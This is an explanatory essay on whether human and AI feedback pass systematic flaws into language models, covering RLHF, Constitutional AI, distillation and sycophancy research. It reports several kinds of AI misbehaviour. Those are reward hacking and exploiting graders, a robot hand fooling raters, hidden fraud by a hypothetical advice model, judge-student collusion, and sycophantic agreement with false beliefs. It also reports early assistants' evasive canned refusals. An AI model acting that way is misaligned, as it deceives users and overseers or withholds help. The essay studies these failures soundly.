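# The case that human feedback already transmits systematic flaws into AI models

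## How human and AI judgments become training signals

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. To make it a useful assistant, developers show it examples of good answers and then reward it for answers that a judge rates highly. At first people supplied both the examples and the ratings. Other AI models now supply a growing share of them, and some researchers think this passes on a new kind of flaw. Sceptics reply that human teachers already pass on systematic flaws, and that an AI teacher changes only the amount of distortion. An AI teacher here means any AI model whose judgments, text or output probabilities are used to train another model, called the student. The dispute depends on how a teacher's mistakes get into the student, which can happen at several points.

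### From raw text to an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words that actually come next more probable. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) for its latest family of models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Nobody grades the model's output at this stage, but the model still learns from the people who wrote the text. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2026) traces invented facts and reproduced social biases to the pretraining objective, which favours probable text over true text. If a misconception appears in the text more often than its correction, the model becomes more likely to produce the misconception than the correction.

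The next method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. The model also learns the writers' errors, so if they hedge everything, it will too. The method is also expensive, and qualities such as tone or tact have no single correct answer to write down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) observes that people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better. This is the main reason developers moved on to comparisons.

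Liu and colleagues give an example of a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, but the record doesn't include the reason. The rater may have known the right name, or the longer and more careful answer may simply have looked more trustworthy. Preference data consists of thousands of such records, and any reason that regularly sways raters, good or bad, creates a pattern in them.

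From these records the developer trains a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B),

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance of either choice, a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives A an 88% chance. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, so the scores summarise what raters chose and measure quality only to the extent that those choices did.

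In the last stage the developer adjusts the assistant itself to earn high scores. Together, the comparisons, the reward model and this final step make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard objective is to choose the model π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is the response that π gives to it, and π_ref is the starting model, normally the one that came out of imitation. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old ones, and the positive number τ sets the price of moving. Without that price the model could drift a long way from normal text in search of quirks in the scoring. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r(x, y)/τ) and rescales, so with a small τ even a slight tilt in the judgments can become a large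 one in behaviour, an effect known as amplification.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method that rearranges the same two formulas so that the comparisons adjust the assistant directly. It is simpler to run, but it fits the same choices under the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so a lopsided set of comparisons is just as much of a problem. For mathematics and programming, developers can also check automatically whether an answer matches the known solution or code passes its tests. Liu and colleagues regard these verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback, because no checker can score helpfulness or tone.

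### Where an AI can take the human's place

An AI can write the example answers. In the best-known demonstration, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. One prompt was a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model complied. The researchers had the model criticise its answer to each prompt using a written principle and then rewrite it, four times in all. Finally, they trained a fresh pretrained model on the rewrites. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewrites were generally less harmful than the originals. A model also wrote most of the prompts, 140,335 of them, while people wrote 42,496.

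An AI can also act as the judge, which is known as AI feedback or RLAIF. Bai and colleagues showed a judge model a conversation, two possible responses labelled A and B, and a principle for choosing between them, then used the probabilities it assigned to "A" and "B" as the label. If the judge put 70% on A, the reward model was trained towards 70%, which worked much better than recording A as the outright winner. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. After the labelling, training worked as it does in ordinary RLHF. In statistical terms, according to Liu and colleagues, an AI's probability of preferring one response stands in for the human probability, and what matters is how closely the two agree and how their disagreements affect later stages.

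The written principles guide the judge model partly as instructions guide human raters. One of the 16 that Bai and colleagues used called for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers drew a principle at random for each comparison and found that this gave steadier reward scores than using a single principle. But the principle doesn't define "wise" or "polite", so the judge model has to rely on what it learned from human text and, in some versions of the experiment, from earlier human ratings too. A follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), cut the list down to roughly "do what's best for humanity" and acknowledged that so short a constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model.

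The confidence of a judgment also affects training. When Bai and colleagues let the AI judge reason in writing before answering, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and models trained on those labels drifted towards extreme responses. The researchers got better behaviour by restricting every label to between 40% and 60%. The labels still recorded which response the judge preferred, but with much less confidence.

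In distillation, the student learns to match a teacher model's output probabilities, which no human could supply. A written example gives the student only one next word at each point. A teacher model gives a probability for every possible next word, such as about 60% for "safe", 30% for "sound" and just under 10% for "closed", with the remainder spread over tens of thousands of others. The student therefore also learns how plausible the alternatives were. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the use of distillation on a large scale. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models, then merged their abilities into one student by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own responses and learns to match the teachers' probabilities for them. This replaced a stage of reinforcement learning that the company had used for its previous generation. The teachers' probabilities give the student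 far more information than a rater's choice of A or B, and people cannot easily inspect that information.

### Who does the judging in 2026

Developers mostly mix human and AI judgments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists synthetic data from other models among the training material and describes later training toward the values in a written constitution. The company also still pays crowd workers to choose between responses. OpenAI appears to do the same. Its public summary of training content for GPT-6 Astra, prepared under the EU's AI Act, includes both synthetic data and human-generated text. OpenAI also said that Astra is its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

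DeepSeek has gone further, at least for tasks that no automatic check can score, by dropping the conventional reward model. The model under training grades responses itself against written rubrics, with what *DeepSeek-V4* calls "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", and reinforcement learning improves its grading and its answering together.

AI labels are common enough in research to serve as the standard of comparison. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) tested whether 80 small programs could label 20,000 pairs of responses more cheaply than an AI judge, and the labels they had to match came from GPT-4, not from people. The programs' labels cost about a fiftieth as much, and reward models trained on them did better on an outside benchmark. Human judgment still enters such pipelines, though it may do so indirectly. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), for example, trains an AI judge so that its scores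 recover the order in which people ranked the responses. Such a judge can pass a human bias on to a model it trains, even if no person rated that model's responses. These descriptions don't give the proportions of human and AI judgment, so any figure for AI's overall share in 2026 would be a guess.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Raters' mistakes often do little damage. Suppose 101 people vote on which of two answers is correct, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because the mistakes largely cancel out. This kind of mistake is called random error, and collecting more votes reduces its effect.

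If each rater is instead right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the wrong answer is better written, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Moving individual accuracy from above one half to below it has taken the majority from nearly always right to nearly always wrong, and a larger crowd would do even worse. This is systematic error, which leans the same way across raters or cases, so collecting more judgments does not cancel it. Both calculations assume independent raters. Raters who tend to make the same mistakes on the same cases are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

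Developers rarely ask 101 people about one pair of answers, but the reward model similarly pools many comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, if raters choose the correct answer 60% of the time, it scores about 0.4 points higher than the wrong one. Careless raters who sometimes choose at random would shrink that lead without reversing it. If raters choose correctly only 40% of the time, the correct answer scores about 0.4 points lower. Training then pushes the assistant towards the worse answer, and more data of the same sort only makes the estimate of that wrong score more precise.

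All this assumes that there is a right answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that majority voting makes sense for objective facts, by the reasoning Condorcet applied to juries in the eighteenth century. But when a developer wants to know what a community finds offensive, the spread of opinion is what the developer is trying to measure, and a minority view is not a mistake. Anyone who claims that raters err systematically therefore has to name the standard they missed, which is easy when the answer they prefer is false but takes some argument when it is too long or too flattering.

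### Inherited flaws and flaws that form in training

A model can inherit flaws from human feedback, and it can also develop flaws that the feedback did not contain. Anthropic's earlier assistants inherited one. They often met sensitive questions with a canned refusal such as "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues traced this to the crowd workers, who had rewarded evasive answers when the company asked them to pick the more harmless response. The flaw was therefore in the preference data before training began. The workers were arguably not careless, since a refusal is harmless, but the question left out part of what the company wanted. For later tests, the company told workers to prefer responses in which the assistant explained its objections.

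The AI-judged models were almost never evasive. But when the researchers trained them for too long, they became overly harsh or added the same reassuring phrase to most answers, telling people who had asked about racial superiority or terrorism that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". No principle required this phrase. Most likely, warm language received slightly higher scores, and training kept reinforcing it long after it had stopped being useful.

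A reward model that is accurate on average can still overrate some unusual responses, and training an assistant to maximize its score tends to produce those responses. Researchers call this over-optimization. The cleanest evidence is a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, described in Lambert's *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF. The researchers used one large reward model as the "gold" standard to label all the comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimized an assistant against the smaller models alone. The assistant's score from the small reward model kept climbing, while its gold score rose and then fell. Since the gold model was correct by stipulation, it had no bias to pass on, so the decline must have arisen between the labels and the finished assistant. Increasing the size of the reward models trained on the gold labels made the decline later and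 less severe.

Lambert reports that even when an automatic check replaces a rater's opinion, models trained on verifiable tasks sometimes exploit the grader or the test software without solving the problem.

The two kinds of flaw are hard to separate in practice, because the soothing formula may well have begun as a faint preference in the AI judge. Comparing the labels with the finished model can distinguish them. If the labels already favour the flaw about as strongly as the model does, the model inherited it. If they don't favour it at all, it formed in training. If they favour it slightly and the model favours it strongly, both processes contributed. Better teachers or better instructions can remove an inherited flaw, but they would not have helped the assistant in the gold-standard experiment, whose teacher was perfect by definition.

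## Three views of what changes when an AI does the teaching

If human raters teach models systematic flaws, and AI teachers learned from humans, it seems natural to expect the same flaws from both. This is the difference-of-degree view. Written out, the argument for it runs:

1. Human judgments contain systematic errors.
2. Training copies those errors into the student and often amplifies them.
3. AI teachers learned to judge from humans, through human text, human ratings or both.
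4. So putting an AI in the human's place changes the size of the distortion and not its nature.

People who hold the difference-in-kind view think AI teachers pass on flaws that human data don't contain, or pass on flaws by routes that human data don't have. A more hopeful group thinks an AI judge with good written principles can keep out flaws that human raters would have introduced. All of them can accept that raters err systematically, so the dispute is about the later steps.

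### Who holds which premise

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that predicts ratings as accurately as possible therefore has to predict these errors too, so it will accurately predict high ratings for responses that fool people. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI that perfectly maximized human ratings would be lethal, but the difference-of-degree view requires only that raters make predictable errors.

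In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about this passage, one participant asks why a slightly wrong reward model would be catastrophic. The other answers that "bias" is misleading because it suggests the data are nearly right, while people's ratings can be wildly wrong in some situations. Small errors everywhere would do little harm, but huge errors in a few places are dangerous because training pushes the model towards those places. For example, queueing takes up 95% of a day at a theme park but perhaps 30% of the memory, so a rating given that evening would be a poor guide to how the day felt.

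In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) gathered evidence that raters make mistakes and that training exploits them. In one experiment they cite, people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors. In another, people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object by rating flat images of its attempts. The raters couldn't judge depth from the images, so the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it.

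In a 2021 guest post on the blog *Cold Takes*, Cotra explained the danger of training for approval with a story. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no references to check. The child may well choose a sycophant, because children can't tell good plans from plans that sound good. In the same way, a financial-advice model that earns approval when its customers seem to get rich might learn to put their money into Ponzi schemes. If people find out later and penalize it, the model may learn to stop or to hide what it is doing.

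Casper and colleagues are the clearest source for the premise that AI teachers learned from humans. They argue that AI feedback "fundamentally depends on humans" because the models giving it learned from human data, and because people write the prompts and decide how to use the results. Liu and colleagues say more loosely that AI feedback "inherits many RLHF concerns". The premise was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because many of today's AI teachers have also trained on text from other models and on automatic checks of mathematics and code. Humans still influence these teachers, but less directly.

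None of these writers draws the conclusion. The full argument combines their points, and they mostly expect AI to be stranger than its human teachers. Casper and colleagues add that machines can have "correlated failure modes not found in humans", such as weakness to some adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model). Yudkowsky calls AI thought "utterly alien on a staggering scale", and Cotra compares AI models to alien employees.

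Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, come closest to the conclusion. They compared seven safety methods against seven conditions in which a method might fail to prevent a catastrophe, and reached the same verdict for RLHF and RLAIF on six. Both methods are cheap enough that companies will use them. Both could fail if, for example, models learn early to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer turns out to be no easier than producing one. The two methods differ only on collusion, because RLAIF's AI judge might cooperate with the model it is judging, and RLHF has no AI judge.

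Two methods can get the same verdict for different reasons, though. RLHF breaks down when models become too capable for people to judge, while RLAIF is at risk when a new model is far more capable than the model judging it. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it concerns catastrophes rather than everyday biases such as favoring long answers.

### A copy can add errors of its own

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. An AI teacher that learned from humans is likely to have some human errors, but it could also have others. A photocopier with scratched glass reproduces the typing errors in a letter and also adds a line to every copy.

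Some notation makes the gap easier to see. Let q be the true quality of a response, and write

human rating = q + b_H + noise,

AI rating = q + b_A + noise,

where b_H and b_A are the systematic errors of the human and AI judges. Both vary from one response to another. On the difference-of-degree view, b_A is roughly k times b_H. If k is 2, AI judges double the human error, and if k is one half, they halve it. The value of k could be different for flattery and for length. On the difference-in-kind view, b_A can be large where b_H is zero, and no value of k turns zero into something else. (A flaw might also reach the student by some route other than the ratings, which these equations leave out.)

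Cotra gives an example of how an error could arise without any mistake in the training labels. Suppose someone trains an image classifier on objects called "thneebs", which all have the same shape and are all red, then asks it to choose between an object of the right shape in another colour and a red object of the wrong shape. Most people would say that the shape makes the thneeb, but a neural network would probably choose the red object. Both rules fit every training example, so the network's own tendencies would determine which one it learned. If this network then labelled objects for a second network, it would teach a mistake that no human had made.

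A defender of the difference-of-degree view can fairly reply that the learner's own tendencies also matter when humans do the teaching, because the reward model in RLHF is itself a neural network. Casper and colleagues point out that reward models can go wrong even when every label is correct, and in the gold-standard experiment by Gao and colleagues, the assistant got worse although its teacher was perfect by definition. With human feedback, a network learns from people and then trains the student. AI feedback usually adds one more network to the chain. The defender can therefore admit that copying adds errors and still argue that an AI teacher only adds another round of a familiar process.

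This version is much harder to refute. Catching an AI judge in a mistake no human would make is no longer enough, because a reward model trained on human ratings might make the same one. The adversarial attacks that Casper and colleagues mention are an example. A string of nonsense characters might fool an AI judge but not a human rater, yet it might also fool a reward model trained on that person's ratings. A fair comparison must be between two students, one from each complete process. But the amended view now depends on a fourth premise, that the extra round of copying adds no new kind of error, and only experiments can establish that.

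### Noisy humans and biased machines

Surveys of the field often contrast noisy human feedback with biased AI feedback. If this contrast is correct, the difference-of-degree view fails at its first premise. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, writes that people often describe human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias". On this account, human raters are inconsistent but diverse, while an AI judge is consistent and repeats its own biases. Lambert offers the same contrast as a rule of thumb in a 2025 textbook on RLHF. Patel cites no study that measured the contrast.

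Srivastava and Aggarwal turn the contrast into equations. They treat a human rating as the true value plus random noise that averages zero, which sets b_H to zero in the notation above. The error in an average of N ratings then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so averaging 100 ratings cuts it to a tenth of the error in a single rating. They assume this about raters rather than showing it, writing that human errors "can typically be modeled" this way. They treat an AI rating as the true value plus a fixed error that depends on the response and doesn't shrink as the developer collects more ratings. Their examples of this fixed error are preferences for verbosity, confidence and agreeableness, which critics of RLHF also find in human raters.

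The claim that human feedback is "high-noise" has good support. In three studies that Casper and colleagues cite, raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time. Support for calling it "low-bias" is much weaker. The people who missed errors in summaries all erred in the same direction, as did Anthropic's crowd workers when they rewarded evasive answers.

Raters can introduce a systematic error just by overlooking things, even if they aren't prejudiced. Casper and colleagues imagine two types of action, A and B. Raters always see that A is worth 1. They recognise B as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its merits and value it at 0. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons and the reward model scores it higher, even though the raters' own valuations of B average 4.

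The contrast is still partly right. If raters lean in different directions, their leanings partly cancel, but asking one AI judge a thousand times doesn't have this effect. How much cancels depends on how varied the raters are. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI reported that about half of its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34, and it had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers. Variety also doesn't cancel errors that nearly everyone makes.

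Part of the confusion comes from measuring AI bias against human preferences. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines an AI judge as biased whenever its probability of preferring a response differs from the human probability. This is reasonable for predicting human preferences, but it doesn't count human bias. Suppose people choose the correct answer 40% of the time and an AI judge chooses it 60% of the time. By this definition the AI judge has a bias of 20 percentage points, and a judge that also chose the correct answer 40% of the time would have none. Finding that AI labels are "biased" in this sense therefore can't show that human labels are better.

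### The case for a difference in kind

The best argument for a difference in kind holds even if humans are biased. It starts from subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that never mention the trait. The difference-of-degree argument assumes that a flaw is present in the judgments or the text, where a careful reader could in principle find it. If a trait can be transmitted through data about something else, reading the data may not reveal it, and deleting bad examples may not remove it, because no example shows the trait.

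Supporters of this view add that the effect seems to depend on the teacher and student having started as the same model or closely related models, a relationship no human rater has with a student. Teaching between related models is also common practice. Constitutional AI used a model to correct its own answers, and Dung and Mai note that RLAIF works even when the judge and the student started from the same model. A shared origin might also make collusion easier, though this is speculation, and collusion is the only failure that separates RLAIF from RLHF in Dung and Mai's comparison.

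A single AI model can also judge millions of comparisons for many developers, so one quirk can appear in all their models at once. Srivastava and Aggarwal worry about loops in which a biased judge trains a student model, the student's flaws feed into the next cycle of training, and each cycle makes the bias stronger and harder to find.

These considerations aren't equally strong. Repetition alone changes only how widely an error spreads. It is a stronger consideration if it also hides the error. Disagreement among raters is a useful sign that something is wrong with a question, and a judge that always gives the same answer removes that sign. But human feedback can hide errors too. Casper and colleagues observe that developers often use human approval both to train a model and to test it, so a flaw that people like will pass the test. Hidden transfer and kinship are harder for the other side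 to treat as differences of degree, because it is hard to say what more or less of them would mean in human feedback.

### Written principles as a remedy

People who are hopeful about AI judges often start from the same complaint about raters. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a forum post from early 2023, repeats Yudkowsky's sentence about predictable errors and then suggests that AI feedback "may offer a solution". It describes essentially the same procedure as Constitutional AI. According to the post, AI feedback would also deal with the cost of human labels, the difficulty of supervising at scale, and RLHF's reliance on a stand-in for human judgment. AI feedback can't deal with that last problem, because it uses a reward model too.

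The main attraction is that people can read a principle and change it. Raters may prefer long answers without knowing it. A developer can instruct an AI judge to ignore length, run it again on the same pairs and compare its choices. Researchers can also work backwards from human ratings. In Inverse Constitutional AI, which both Coyne and Patel discuss, a language model reads preference data and writes principles that would explain the choices. If one of them were "prefer the longer answer", the developer could delete it before an AI judge applied it. On this view, b_A could be smaller than b_H for the flaws that someone has noticed and written down.

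People still have to choose the principles. Coyne points out that when designers pick them, the AI judge extends the designers' own views, much as some human annotators do. The designers' blind spots may then replace the raters'. A variation called Collective Constitutional AI widens the group by taking principles from members of the public, but a model still has to interpret what they wrote. A principle can forbid a known flaw more easily than one nobody has thought of, or one in the judge's understanding of the principle itself.

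The evidence so far is more encouraging about AI judges in general than about their ability to remove human flaws. Patel cites work by Lee and colleagues (2024), in which people showed no significant preference between models trained on human and AI feedback for summaries and helpful dialogue, and rated the AI-taught models as more harmless. AI judges can evidently do the job, but the result can't show that they removed human flaws, because people did the final scoring and would have approved of any flaw they shared with the original raters. Patel also describes a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that many of RLAIF's gains may come from using a much stronger model as the judge, and that simply imitating that model's answers could beat the full procedure. Some of the gains may therefore come from the judge's greater ability rather than the instructions it was given.

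### Four tests for a difference in kind

The word "nature" in the difference-of-degree view could refer to what a flaw is, how it reaches the student, or how it responds to treatment, so no single experiment will settle the dispute. Any of four results would count against the view that only the amount of distortion changes, but none would show by itself that the new flaw was large or dangerous.

It is almost impossible to show that an AI teacher has a flaw no human teacher has, since somebody somewhere has made nearly every mistake. Researchers could instead have an AI judge and human raters compare the same pairs of responses, and look for cases where the AI has a strong preference and the humans, on average, don't. They would then train one student model on each set of labels, keeping everything else the same. If the student trained on human labels also has the flaw, the flaw came from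 something the two training setups share, as defenders of the difference-of-degree view would predict.

One view is that an AI teacher can pass on traits through **a channel that human data lack**. To test this, researchers remove every reference to a trait from the teacher's output and check whether the student acquires it anyway. They need to compare the result with human writing filtered the same way, because people's word choice can also reveal their opinions. Distillation is a special case because it transmits probabilities that no person could supply. The channel certainly exists in that case, and the question is whether it transmits flaws.

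**Dependence on kinship.** To test whether traits pass more readily between related models, researchers can take two unrelated starting models, make a teacher from each, and train a student from each starting model on each teacher's data. Comparing two students of a single teacher isn't enough, since one may just be a quicker learner. If traits pass mainly when teacher and student share a starting model, the visible content of the data can't be the whole explanation, because both students of each teacher saw the same data. Human teachers can't produce this pattern, because they don't share a starting model with any student.

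**Failure of the usual corrections.** Developers can often improve human data by adding raters, rewriting the instructions, balancing the lengths of answers or removing bad examples, and they can try the same repairs on AI data. Liu and colleagues also describe a method that combines many biased AI labels with a few careful human ones to recover human preferences. If that works, the AI's error is consistent enough to be measured and corrected with a few human labels, although the method would also restore any human flaws. It could not correct a trait that doesn't show up in the labels. Casper and colleagues class some problems with human feedback as "fundamental", meaning that no improvement within RLHF can fully solve them. A failed repair on AI data therefore counts as a difference in kind only if the same repair succeeds on human data.

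## Whether human raters teach models to agree with users

People generally like to hear that they are right. If raters give higher marks to answers that agree with the user, training on those marks should produce a model that agrees too often. Researchers therefore often blame human feedback for sycophancy, or agreeing with or praising a user when the facts or the situation call for correction. If this explanation is correct, sycophancy is evidence for the first two premises of the difference-of-degree view, that human judgments contain systematic errors and that training copies and amplifies them.

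The explanation could be wrong in several ways. Raters might favour agreement only when the user is right, which would not be an error. Their preference for agreement might be weaker than their preference for accuracy. Or the model might have learned to flatter before any rater saw its answers.

### Fifteen thousand choices

Most later work on the subject starts from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. The researchers first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. GPT-4 correctly told a user that China produced the most rice in 2020, but when the user questioned the answer without giving a reason, it apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 admitted to mistakes it hadn't made on 98% of the questions in this test. The assistants also commented more warmly on the same argument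 when the user claimed to like it.

To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which Anthropic's crowd workers had chosen the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, which was more polite and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. The researchers then looked for the weights that best predicted the workers' choices:

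P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature. This is still the Bradley-Terry rule, but the difference in scores is now a sum of human-readable features. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on the same dataset, predicted about 72%, so the 23 features capture nearly everything the large model had learned to predict.

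With everything else equal, a single feature raised the probability that raters preferred a response from 50% to up to about 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. A rater choosing between a true correction and a pleasing falsehood therefore has a reason to pick either, and the regression doesn't show which one the rater would pick in a particular case.

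The analysis depends on GPT-4 correctly labelling which responses are truthful. If it missed some errors that the crowd workers noticed, or the reverse, the weights would be slightly wrong. Sharma and colleagues checked the labels by hand and got similar results when Claude 2 did the labelling. A more basic limitation is that "matches the user's beliefs" covers correct beliefs as well as mistaken ones. Holding truthfulness constant helps, but many conversations have no single true answer, and agreeing with a user's taste in poetry, for example, isn't a fault.

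### What optimization did to Claude 2

The same researchers examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Its results are weaker evidence about people, because people supplied only the helpfulness judgments it was trained on, while an AI supplied the harmlessness judgments.

The researchers used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and the answer that a reward model scores highest is selected. A larger N gives the reward model more influence over the result. As N rose from 1 to 32, the selected answers became less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem. If the reward model had always scored agreement higher, both errors would have become more likely.

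By contrast, as Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Claude 2 against this reward model, the assistant repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback depended more on what the user claimed to like. Some sycophancy was already present when this stage began, so human ratings can't have been its only source. But the training didn't remove it, although a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have.

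Sharma and colleagues also began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant acknowledged the request. The same reward model then consistently selected less sycophantic answers. It had evidently learned something about which answers were truthful that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect.

### Raters who believe the wrong answer

For a more direct test, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and from a podcast about dubious health advice. GPT-4 suggested the rest, which the researchers checked. In each case a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One possible response corrected the user, another corrected them and explained why, and a third agreed persuasively.

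The Claude 2 reward model scored the persuasive agreement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreement higher 45% of the time. The researchers then showed five crowd workers each pair of an explained correction and a persuasive agreement. The workers usually chose the correction too, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. (The 45% describes the reward model and not the workers.)

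These workers were not the users who held the misconception, so they had nothing to gain from flattery. They also had no internet access. A worker who picked the false answer had probably found it convincing or already believed it. The test therefore measures raters' ability to spot a persuasive falsehood more than a wish to please the user.

The test was also deliberately hard. To produce each agreeing answer, Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 attempts and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Ordinary answers would be less persuasive, although a capable model trained hard for approval might eventually write answers this persuasive. If most raters are fooled on a subject, adding more raters of the same kind won't help.

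### How a slight preference grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how much difference an edge of 5 or 6 points can make, since it sounds too small to explain an assistant that apologises for correct answers. They started from the standard solution to the RLHF objective, which weights each response y by exp(β·r(y)), where r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of optimization, written earlier as 1/τ.

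Let A(y) be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues proved that

new share agreeing − old share agreeing = Cov(A(y), exp(β·r(y))) / Z,

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's responses and Z is the average of exp(β·r(y)) over the same responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses have a larger average weight exp(β·r(y)) than corrections. If optimization is weak, the condition is simpler still: agreement spreads if agreeing responses have the higher average reward.

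The difference in reward has to come from the raters. Their preference between the two types of answer is visible only in mixed pairs, where one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that preference. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule, the sign of the average log-odds determines which type of answer has the higher average reward.

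An example shows how quickly this can add up. Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers agree with a false belief and 70% correct it. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, and all answers of one type have the same reward. Agreeing answers then have a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20 points. After training, their share is

0.3·exp(0.20β) / (0.3·exp(0.20β) + 0.7).

At strength 1 this is about 34%, and at strength 5 it is about 54%. The raters never became any fonder of agreement, but most of the model's answers now endorse the false belief. Other levels of preference give the following shares, again starting from 30%:

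| Raters prefer agreement | Strength 1 | Strength 5 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| 52% of the time | 32% | 39% | 49% |
| 55% of the time | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 60% of the time | 39% | 76% | 96% |

Amplification works in both directions, so raters who slightly prefer corrections produce a model that almost always corrects the user. The result also depends on the starting model. If only 2% of its answers agree with the false belief, the same 55% preference raises the share to just 5% at strength 5, so a model that rarely agrees with the false belief at the start is fairly well protected.

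The example unrealistically assumes that every agreeing answer is equally attractive. Suppose instead that agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of mixed pairs, but are so bad in the remaining tenth that they win only 1% of the time. They still win 54% of mixed comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are slightly negative because the rare lopsided losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Weak optimization would therefore make the model slightly less sycophantic, even though raters chose the agreeing answer in most mixed comparisons.

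Variety can also have the opposite effect. If every correction has a reward of 0, nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of −0.2, and the tenth, an especially persuasive one, has a reward of 1, then agreeing answers have a lower average reward than corrections. At strength 0.5 their share falls slightly below 30%, but at strength 5 it rises to about 87%, nearly all of it the persuasive kind. Shapira and colleagues warn about this effect, which means that an average taken over ordinary answers can be a poor guide to heavily optimized ones. The persuasive falsehoods that Sharma and colleagues selected from 4,096 attempts could cause this problem.

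### How often the reward leans toward agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement, which the theorem doesn't show. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong opinion or an unjustified challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest.

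Best-of-N sampling then produced the result that the theory predicted. Stronger selection made the chosen answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The reward scores used to sort the prompts came from answers written by a different model, so the result was not just the same scores measured twice.

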